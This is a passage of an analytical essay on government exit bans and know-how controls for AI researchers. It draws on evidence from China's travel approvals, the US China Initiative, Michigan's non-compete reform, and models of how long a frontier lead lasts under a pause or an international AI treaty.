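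The evidence on investors is also imprecise. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in 2025, the most since records began in 2006. That outflow came before the new exit regulation and included much household money unconnected to AI. Gao regards it as a reason for the controls rather than a result of them. A Beijing immigration agent told the Globe and Mail, in the story on ChinaTechNews, that enquiries about New Zealand had risen sharply, but she said the rise began with that country's more generous investor visa.

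Foreign companies must also consider exit bans unrelated to technology. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group cited in the same story, found some 136,000 Chinese court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025 and a tenfold increase over five years. In September 2026 the US State Department warned Americans about exit bans imposed without a fair process. An executive deciding whether to send a team to Shanghai may not distinguish between a court's ban over an unpaid debt and a ministry's ban over technology. There is no public estimate of how much investment China has lost as a result.

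### The China Initiative

The United States has better data on the harm caused by suspicion. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. Many cases concerned scientists' failure to disclose ties to Chinese institutions in grant applications rather than stolen secrets.

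Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was among the accused. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department stopped using the initiative's name in early 2022, though critics doubted that its practices had changed much.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them, and 84 per cent of this group cited fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form as a reason. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents said they wanted to contribute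 to American leadership in science.

The survey probably overstates the fear. The researchers had no national list from which to draw a random sample, and people upset by the investigations had more reason to answer. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case. They acknowledge that the selection of respondents and respondents' wish to give approved answers would exaggerate the harm, but two similar surveys gave consistent results. The initiative was also only one source of anxiety. Of those who gave reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hatred and violence.

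Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, and a summary from SCCEI, Stanford University's centre on China's economy, gives the departure data from the published version of the study. It counts 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then left. Asia Times reports that this total covers 2010 to 2021. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those leaving went to China.

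That increase looks less dramatic beside the earlier trend. ICAS's *Coming Home* gives roughly 900 departures in 2010, 1,400 in 2015 and 2,621 in 2021. On these figures, departures grew by about 9 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015 and 11 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. China was spending heavily on science throughout, and the pandemic disrupted travel in the last two years. The initiative may well have pushed some people out, but many of the later departures would probably have happened without it.

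The effect on students is easier to measure. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that tension between the United States and China made ethnically Chinese students 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who graduated 4 per cent less likely to stay, relative to a comparison group. The United States seems to have lost more of these students before they arrived than after they graduated.

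### American visas since 2025

American policy has become less welcoming since then, though not consistently. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August President Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September the administration announced a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, as Particle.news' *At Least 85 U.S.-Based Scientists Have Moved to China Since 2024* notes.

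In December 2026, Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had imposed a $100,000 fee for staying to work after an American degree under Optional Practical Training. Huxiu also reported that American student visas had fallen 23 per cent and that applications from abroad for doctoral programmes starting in 2026–27 were down 21 per cent. Over the same period, the two main American science funders froze or ended more than 8,000 grants. Applicants could be reacting to the fees, the lost funding or the political mood, so these declines do not measure the effect of research-security rules.

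Chinese students in American science programmes are now roughly split between staying and returning, according to a survey that ICAS cites. ICAS contrasts this with a stay rate of 87 per cent a decade earlier, but that figure comes from new doctoral graduates, who are much further into an American career than most students. The stay rate has probably fallen, but by less than the gap between the two figures.

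Established researchers have reacted less. Among top AI researchers working in the United States, the share with first degrees from Chinese universities was 4 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2022. Most of these graduates had come years earlier. If fewer doctoral students start in 2026, American AI companies will notice the shortage mainly around 2031, when those students would have graduated.

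### Michigan's non-compete accident

The best evidence on what happens when the law makes it harder to change jobs comes from Michigan, where a 1905 law made non-compete agreements void. In March 1985 the legislature repealed that law as part of a reform of competition law, apparently without noticing that this lifted the ban. Two local labour lawyers interviewed for Marx, Strumsky and Fleming's *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008) recalled no debate or lobbying beforehand. Employers could suddenly enforce agreements that had been void, and inventors had had no reason to prepare.

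The study tracked 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before the change. It counted a job move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After 1985, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 per cent less likely to move relative to inventors in the other states. The fall was larger for people whose skills suited one company or a narrow technical field, as would be true of many engineers who train large AI models.

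Inventors elsewhere began moving more often, and Michigan inventors did not keep up, though they moved no less often than before. Patent records also omit engineers who never patent and jobs that produce no patents. The 19.8 per cent figure comes from a working paper and depends on the statistical model, but the published *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* also finds that enforcement reduced mobility.

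Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage*, found that enforcing non-competes in Michigan caused a "brain drain" of inventors to states where employers could not enforce them, such as California. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. Enforcement could therefore help a company keep an average engineer from joining a local rival while causing the state to lose better ones.

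Employers also found that the rule made it harder to hire. One of the lawyers said employers had liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" but came to realise that they had lost a "hiring sword". The wider economic damage is less certain. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, used the same change in the law and found little support for the common view that enforcing non-competes discourages start-ups.

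### From state lines to borders

The Michigan case only partly supports the prediction that national controls will drive away a country's best researchers. As in Michigan, people with rare skills feel a restriction most because few employers can use what they know, and the best of them have the most offers elsewhere.

But an inventor in Detroit could escape a non-compete by moving to San Francisco, where she needed no visa and spoke the same language. An exit ban blocks people from leaving, so it should be harder to escape than a Michigan non-compete, at least for those who cannot get around the border controls. People the ban does not yet cover can still choose another country. A student in London can decide not to return, and an engineer on a two-year posting to Singapore can look for a local job before the posting ends. The country would then lose people earlier in their careers, when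 its government knows less about which of them will become important.

The effect also depends on how many people are covered. Non-competes can affect any employee who signs one, but if officials restrict only a few hundred people, and everyone knows roughly who they are, most engineers have little reason to move. China's reported system gives engineers more reason to worry because officials have published no criteria and keep adding names. Michigan's experience makes it plausible that controls drive some engineers away, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a country.

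### Papers, conferences and licences

Controls can also reduce what researchers learn from each other, even if no one moves. Starting in 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists who had not disclosed foreign ties. According to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, American scientists with collaborators in China then became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries. The study covers only the first few years, and medical researchers depend on federal grants far more than AI companies do. But because the study compares scientists who all had foreign collaborators, a general decline in international research cannot explain the gap.

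*Pandora's Box* records that in 2024 the NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged "unintended consequences" for Asian researchers. But in May 2025 the agency stopped letting American grant holders pass money to partners in any foreign country until it had a new system for tracking the funds.

Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China began to cite American papers less often, while American researchers on average cited work from China as much as before. The drop in citations is weak evidence that Chinese scientists learned less from American research, because the papers were public and they could still read them.

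The effect of missed conferences is harder to assess. Liang Wenfeng's absence from the 2025 Paris summit is one known case, but nobody has published a count of the meetings Chinese researchers have missed because of travel approvals. They probably lose more than the talks, which they could watch online. Much of what people learn at a conference comes from informal conversations, such as asking a stranger over dinner why a method failed. Chinese labs lose these conversations, and so do the foreigners who would have asked them questions.

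Licensing costs money even when officials approve almost every application. An engineer waiting for a deemed-export licence draws her full salary but can do only part of her job. Her employer pays lawyers to classify the technology and may leave her off the project. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total cost to AI companies. Anthropic's worldwide suspension of two models in June 2026 suggests that a sudden rule can cost far more than licensing delays.

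### Attraction and its limits

Alexander Yen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argues in an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that open societies should keep researchers by giving them reasons to stay. He wants more public research funding, better access to computing power and few security restrictions on their movement. He also suggests a visa that would let AI specialists move easily between Australia, Britain and the United States, so that someone who left one ally might still work for another.

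Yen gives two examples of researchers China attracted with resources. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist convicted of hiding his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, is now rebuilding his research in Shenzhen. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 for a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. Yen adds that Zhu's identity had become a source of suspicion in America. The China Initiative, which Yen attributes to the Biden administration, began under Trump and was already in force when Zhu left. A bigger research budget might have kept Zhu in Los Angeles, but it would not have removed the suspicion.

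The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* makes a similar case for the United States. It argues that America's advantage is its ability to attract foreigners and put them to productive use, and that limiting access risks hurting American research more than it hurts China.

The main objection to openness, which Yen takes seriously, is that it leaves a strategic asymmetry. Beijing can offer an American lab's chief scientist a larger budget while refusing to let a Chinese lab's chief scientist accept a similar offer from California. Yen wrote that no prominent researcher had publicly moved from a Western AI company to a Chinese one, but Wu Yonghui had left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu had later left OpenAI for Tencent. Attractive offers work on most people most of the time, but a government that fears losing a particular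 researcher may want more certainty than a pay rise can give.

Yen proposes a limited set of conditions. Where the public has paid to train someone or given her access to scarce resources, he thinks it may ask for a cooling-off period, repayment or reports on later jobs. He would also let institutions consider how likely a person is to leave when they decide whom to hire and train, as long as they don't discriminate by nationality or ethnicity. That would be hard to do fairly, because a manager who must guess which of two equally good engineers is more likely to leave will probably look at where their parents live.

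A paid cooling-off period, like the one Google DeepMind already uses, seems the best of these ideas. Repayment needs a low cap, because a bill of several years' salary would work much like the Soviet tax on educated emigrants, and a wealthy foreign employer could pay it. Requiring people to report later jobs would be a small burden, but it depends on them telling the truth from abroad.

The retention figures are somewhat encouraging for open societies. The United States has no exit ban, yet it keeps a larger share of the top AI researchers it educates than China does. The Carnegie Endowment study gives a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visas as the likely reasons for China's recent gains. But Europe keeps only 60 per cent, so the freedom to leave does little to retain researchers when the better jobs are elsewhere. Attracting them is expensive, and a small country may be unable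 to match American or Chinese companies' offers.

### What restricted people lose

Exit restrictions harm the people they keep at home, who lose jobs, and often pay, that they would have had abroad. Governments may leave this out when they calculate the cost of a restriction, because they tend to count lost recruits and investment. Even Michigan's much milder rule on noncompete clauses had this effect. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after 1985 and that those who did earned less, which implies that they could no longer use all their skills.

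The controls do personal as well as financial harm. Igor Boldyrev missed his mother's funeral because Russia would not let him travel. In China, some executives' spouses and children reportedly need approval for a short trip, though they may know nothing about chips or AI. A daughter admitted to a foreign university may have to wait for an official to decide whether her father is too important for her to go. The uncertainty affects many more families than officials refuse, because people who think they might be on a list may stop making plans.

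Suspicion harms researchers even in countries where everyone is free to leave. One scientist who answered Xie and colleagues' survey, an American citizen and winner of a prestigious federal award for young researchers, had given up his academic post because of what he saw as an anti-Chinese atmosphere. He regretted becoming a citizen. Gang Chen's students, who had also done nothing wrong, lost their laboratory.

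Governments and employers can cover some of these costs. Western funders paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home, and an AI lab can pay an engineer's salary during a cooling-off year. Under an exit ban, the engineer bears the loss herself, so the ban appears to cost the government little, and officials have little reason to end it once her knowledge is out of date.

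## What the controls could do during an AI slowdown

If one country limits frontier AI development and others do not, some of its researchers may want to carry on because they love the work or think the limit is a mistake, and a lab abroad may offer to hire them. The government then has to decide whether stopping them is worth the trouble.

No government is publicly known to have used exit controls for this purpose. The slowdowns of 2026 were short, and companies chose them. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. A delay that short gives researchers little reason to emigrate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made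 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that would set the pace of AI development.

Governments have shown less interest in slowing AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, according to the Center for American Progress. China's travel approvals have a different aim, which 黃 describes as keeping technology and expertise from reaching the United States.

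### One departure or ten

Suppose 200 people know how to train a frontier model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of moving to a foreign lab in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay for the year is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500, so at least one departure is almost certain. On average, ten people would leave each year, and the chance of ten or more leaving is about 54.5 per cent.

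If controls cut each person's chance of leaving to 1 per cent, there is still an 87 per cent chance that somebody leaves, but the chance that ten or more leave falls to 0.004 per cent. One person can carry an idea, such as a learning-rate schedule, while rebuilding a team takes several people who know different parts of the work. Imperfect controls may therefore do little to stop ideas from spreading but still make it very hard to rebuild a team abroad.

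These numbers are invented but not absurd. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. It also cites David Luan, head of an Amazon AI lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers and found that 13 had left American institutions after six years, a rate of about 2.3 per cent a year. A slowdown could raise that rate.

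The controls also protect less over longer periods. If a good control keeps each researcher's chance of leaving at 1 per cent a year, that chance adds up to 4.9 per cent over five years, and the chance of ten or more departures rises to about 52 per cent. This is roughly the same risk as in one year without controls.

The weakest assumption is that people decide separately whether to leave. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In August four senior Google researchers left to found a start-up together. Fortune (2026) described a series of departures from the start-up Thinking Machines to OpenAI, which one former OpenAI researcher attributed mostly to money. One major departure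 can prompt more, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Changing employer is easier than changing country, but moving with friends probably makes emigration easier too.

At the extreme, the 200 might work in twenty teams of ten, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaving as a group each year. The average is still two departures a year. The chance that anyone leaves in a given year drops to 18 per cent, but anyone who leaves does so with their whole team. A more realistic mixture splits the risk evenly between people leaving alone and whole teams leaving.

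| Yearly chance for each person | At least one leaves | Ten or more leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, everyone deciding alone | over 99.9% | 54.5% |
| 1%, everyone deciding alone | 87% | 0.004% |
| 1%, half alone and half in teams of ten | 67% | 9.5% |
| 1%, only in whole teams of ten | 18% | 18% |

The conclusion about teams is therefore only partly right. Controls still help, but a government that relied on the 0.004 per cent figure would be badly misled. It would do better to watch for group moves, especially in the weeks after a team leader resigns.

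### How long a method stays secret

The best recent estimate of how far ahead insiders are is an informed guess. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that access to a frontier lab's private information is worth about as much as seeing all semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. Lab employees whom Buck asked gave similar answers. But Buck was judging how useful the information is for AI safety, and hears far more gossip than an engineer in another country would. A foreign lab that wants to build models might therefore be further behind.

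Some secrets last longer. OpenAI spent about ten months keeping quiet about the work that led to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers.

To assess how much such secrets matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to attribute differences in scores on a general-knowledge benchmark to computing power, progress shared across the field, the developer, and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Shared progress over the period improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power would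 have, while the computing power used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to get the same result. During a slowdown, an emigrant could be most useful in developing these models, because a lab outside the slowdown may be short of chips and need to use them efficiently. However, the study can't separate the effect of engineers' knowledge from that of a company's datasets, and its data end before most of the reasoning models appeared.

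Greater secrecy would slow followers without stopping them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with less computing power keep catching up in the long run as long as the field shares any progress.

### What a halt by one country would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. But the size of a lead doesn't reliably predict how long it will last after the leader stops, because the follower has been learning from the leader.

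*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a follower catches up with a leader that halts. Each month the follower gains whatever its own research produces, plus about 11 per cent of the remaining gap through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. A follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. As the gap narrows after the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

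The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much time know-how controls could add. With Gan's fitted numbers, halving diffusion stretches the 12 months to about 15, and ending it stretches them to about 20. Even perfect secrecy would add only about eight months, because the follower's own research keeps getting faster as the follower installs more chips. Controls on people would add less, because knowledge also spreads through papers, products and rumours. Gan fitted the model to a scenario, not to measurements, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the number of months.

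### Ways round the controls

If a parliament debates an exit ban for four months, the people the government most wants to keep may use that time to leave. InternetUA reports Bloomberg's view that China's controls may make ambitious specialists decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A notice period already in an employment contract avoids the rush because it binds people before anyone announces a slowdown.

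An engineer can also work for a foreign lab without leaving home. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. An exit ban would not prevent this, because much of an AI engineer's work can be done remotely. She could monitor a failing run from another country and identify which chip to check.

Rivals may not need to hire a lab's researchers to learn its methods. Buck writes that Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI apparently even assumed, wrongly, that its competitors had discovered its approach to reasoning. When several labs work on the same problems with similar tools, one may discover another's method independently within a few months. And if anyone publishes the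 method, restrictions on the people who knew it first protect only their unwritten skill.

AI systems may also supply some of the expertise eventually. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a system that learns to reproduce published results by deciding what to investigate, fitting experiments to a budget and judging whether a replication has worked. Its developers trained it on short tasks with little computing power. Such a system could help a foreign lab absorb the open literature faster, but it would have no paper to work from if the method were secret.

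The larger worry is that AI research itself will be automated. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 stating that those companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the employees are right, a government running a slowdown should care more about who can copy or use the strongest models than about which researchers leave the country. But Axios notes that companies still place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who can direct the work.

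### When the destination refuses the work

A researcher gains little by emigrating if the work is also illegal in the new country. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is based on this idea. MIRI is a California organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22.

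The draft restricts training as well as research into better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and members could allow controlled research under supervision. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Beijing would therefore face the same restrictions. She could still move to a country outside the treaty, but members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to that country.

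Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a project that once took 2,700 chips would take 100, which is much easier to hide. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This looks manageable for 5,000 people, but the draft's commentary concedes that a handful working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

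The draft's articles on research and its verification contain no exit ban. An exit ban could damage the treaty, because the draft relies on whistleblowers, offers them asylum and safe passage, and prohibits restricting their movement in retaliation. A government that was cheating would want to stop engineers who knew about a secret training run from leaving the country.

One objection to the draft is that tracking researchers gives governments a tool for repression. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow authority and shared international control would limit abuse. Their reply is persuasive only to the extent that one believes superintelligence is near, while a government that keeps a register of scientists' jobs can misuse it whether or not the danger was real.

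AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China slow AI development together and make almost all AI research public, while keeping model weights protected. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, explains that outsiders, including rival companies' engineers, could then see whether a lab was breaking the rules. However, companies would lose enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. Know-how controls between countries in the agreement would be pointless, since a departing researcher would have few secrets left to take. Countries outside the agreement would get the same knowledge without giving anything in return.

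In the discussion under the AI 2040 announcement, one critic argued that publishing everything would let somebody find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The critic wanted only cleared researchers to see advanced work, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's labs. One of the plan's authors answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that both governments would then know of any such method, and either could use it in secret. The critic's proposal would keep the method from third countries, but it would not make the two governments trust each other.

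An agreement also gets harder to keep over time. In Gan's example, both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a side that cheats needs less and less time to pull ahead. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both until about month 19. It would remain worthwhile until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worthwhile even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much. Watching where a few hundred leading researchers work is probably one of the cheaper parts of monitoring, and it doesn't require anyone to stay in the country.

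### A short, paid restriction

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. A country that slowed AI development first and negotiated afterwards would need some measures to cover the months in between.

A government could restrict only the 200 people in the model, for six to twelve months. They would agree not to do frontier development for a lab outside the slowdown, but could still travel, emigrate or take other work. A judge could release anyone whose knowledge had become public. If their pay averaged $2 million a year each, replacing it would cost $400 million a year. The same terms for all 5,000 technical staff would cost $10 billion a year, which is one reason a government might be tempted by an unpaid ban.

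Salary alone might not keep researchers from leaving. Nolan reports that researchers change employers partly for shares in companies about to go public, and a foreign lab could offer those too. Interesting work would help. Gan's agreement lets safety research continue during the pause, and a researcher who spends the year on it has more reason to stay than Alexander Lerner had when Soviet officials kept him in Moscow without a job. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so officials would have to decide which projects to allow under the limit.

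A broad exit ban catches people whose importance officials have missed, as well as the junior staff whom a re-formed team would need. It also avoids a risk of a narrow ban, which might give foreign recruiters a list of the 200 most useful names if it leaked. But a broad ban stops thousands of people who had no plans to join a foreign lab from leaving the country, gives those it does not yet cover a reason to leave, and would be much harder to defend in court.

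The narrow restriction would probably fail to stop the most determined researcher, who could turn down the money, move abroad and ignore the contract. It is more likely to stop the colleagues she wants to bring, many of whom would rather be paid to stay at home for a year than break an agreement. That is useful if the slowdown is short, but Plan A's pause lasts five years and the MIRI draft allows for decades. Paying the same 200 people not to work for that long would not be sensible, and by then foreign labs would most want the researchers who had kept working.
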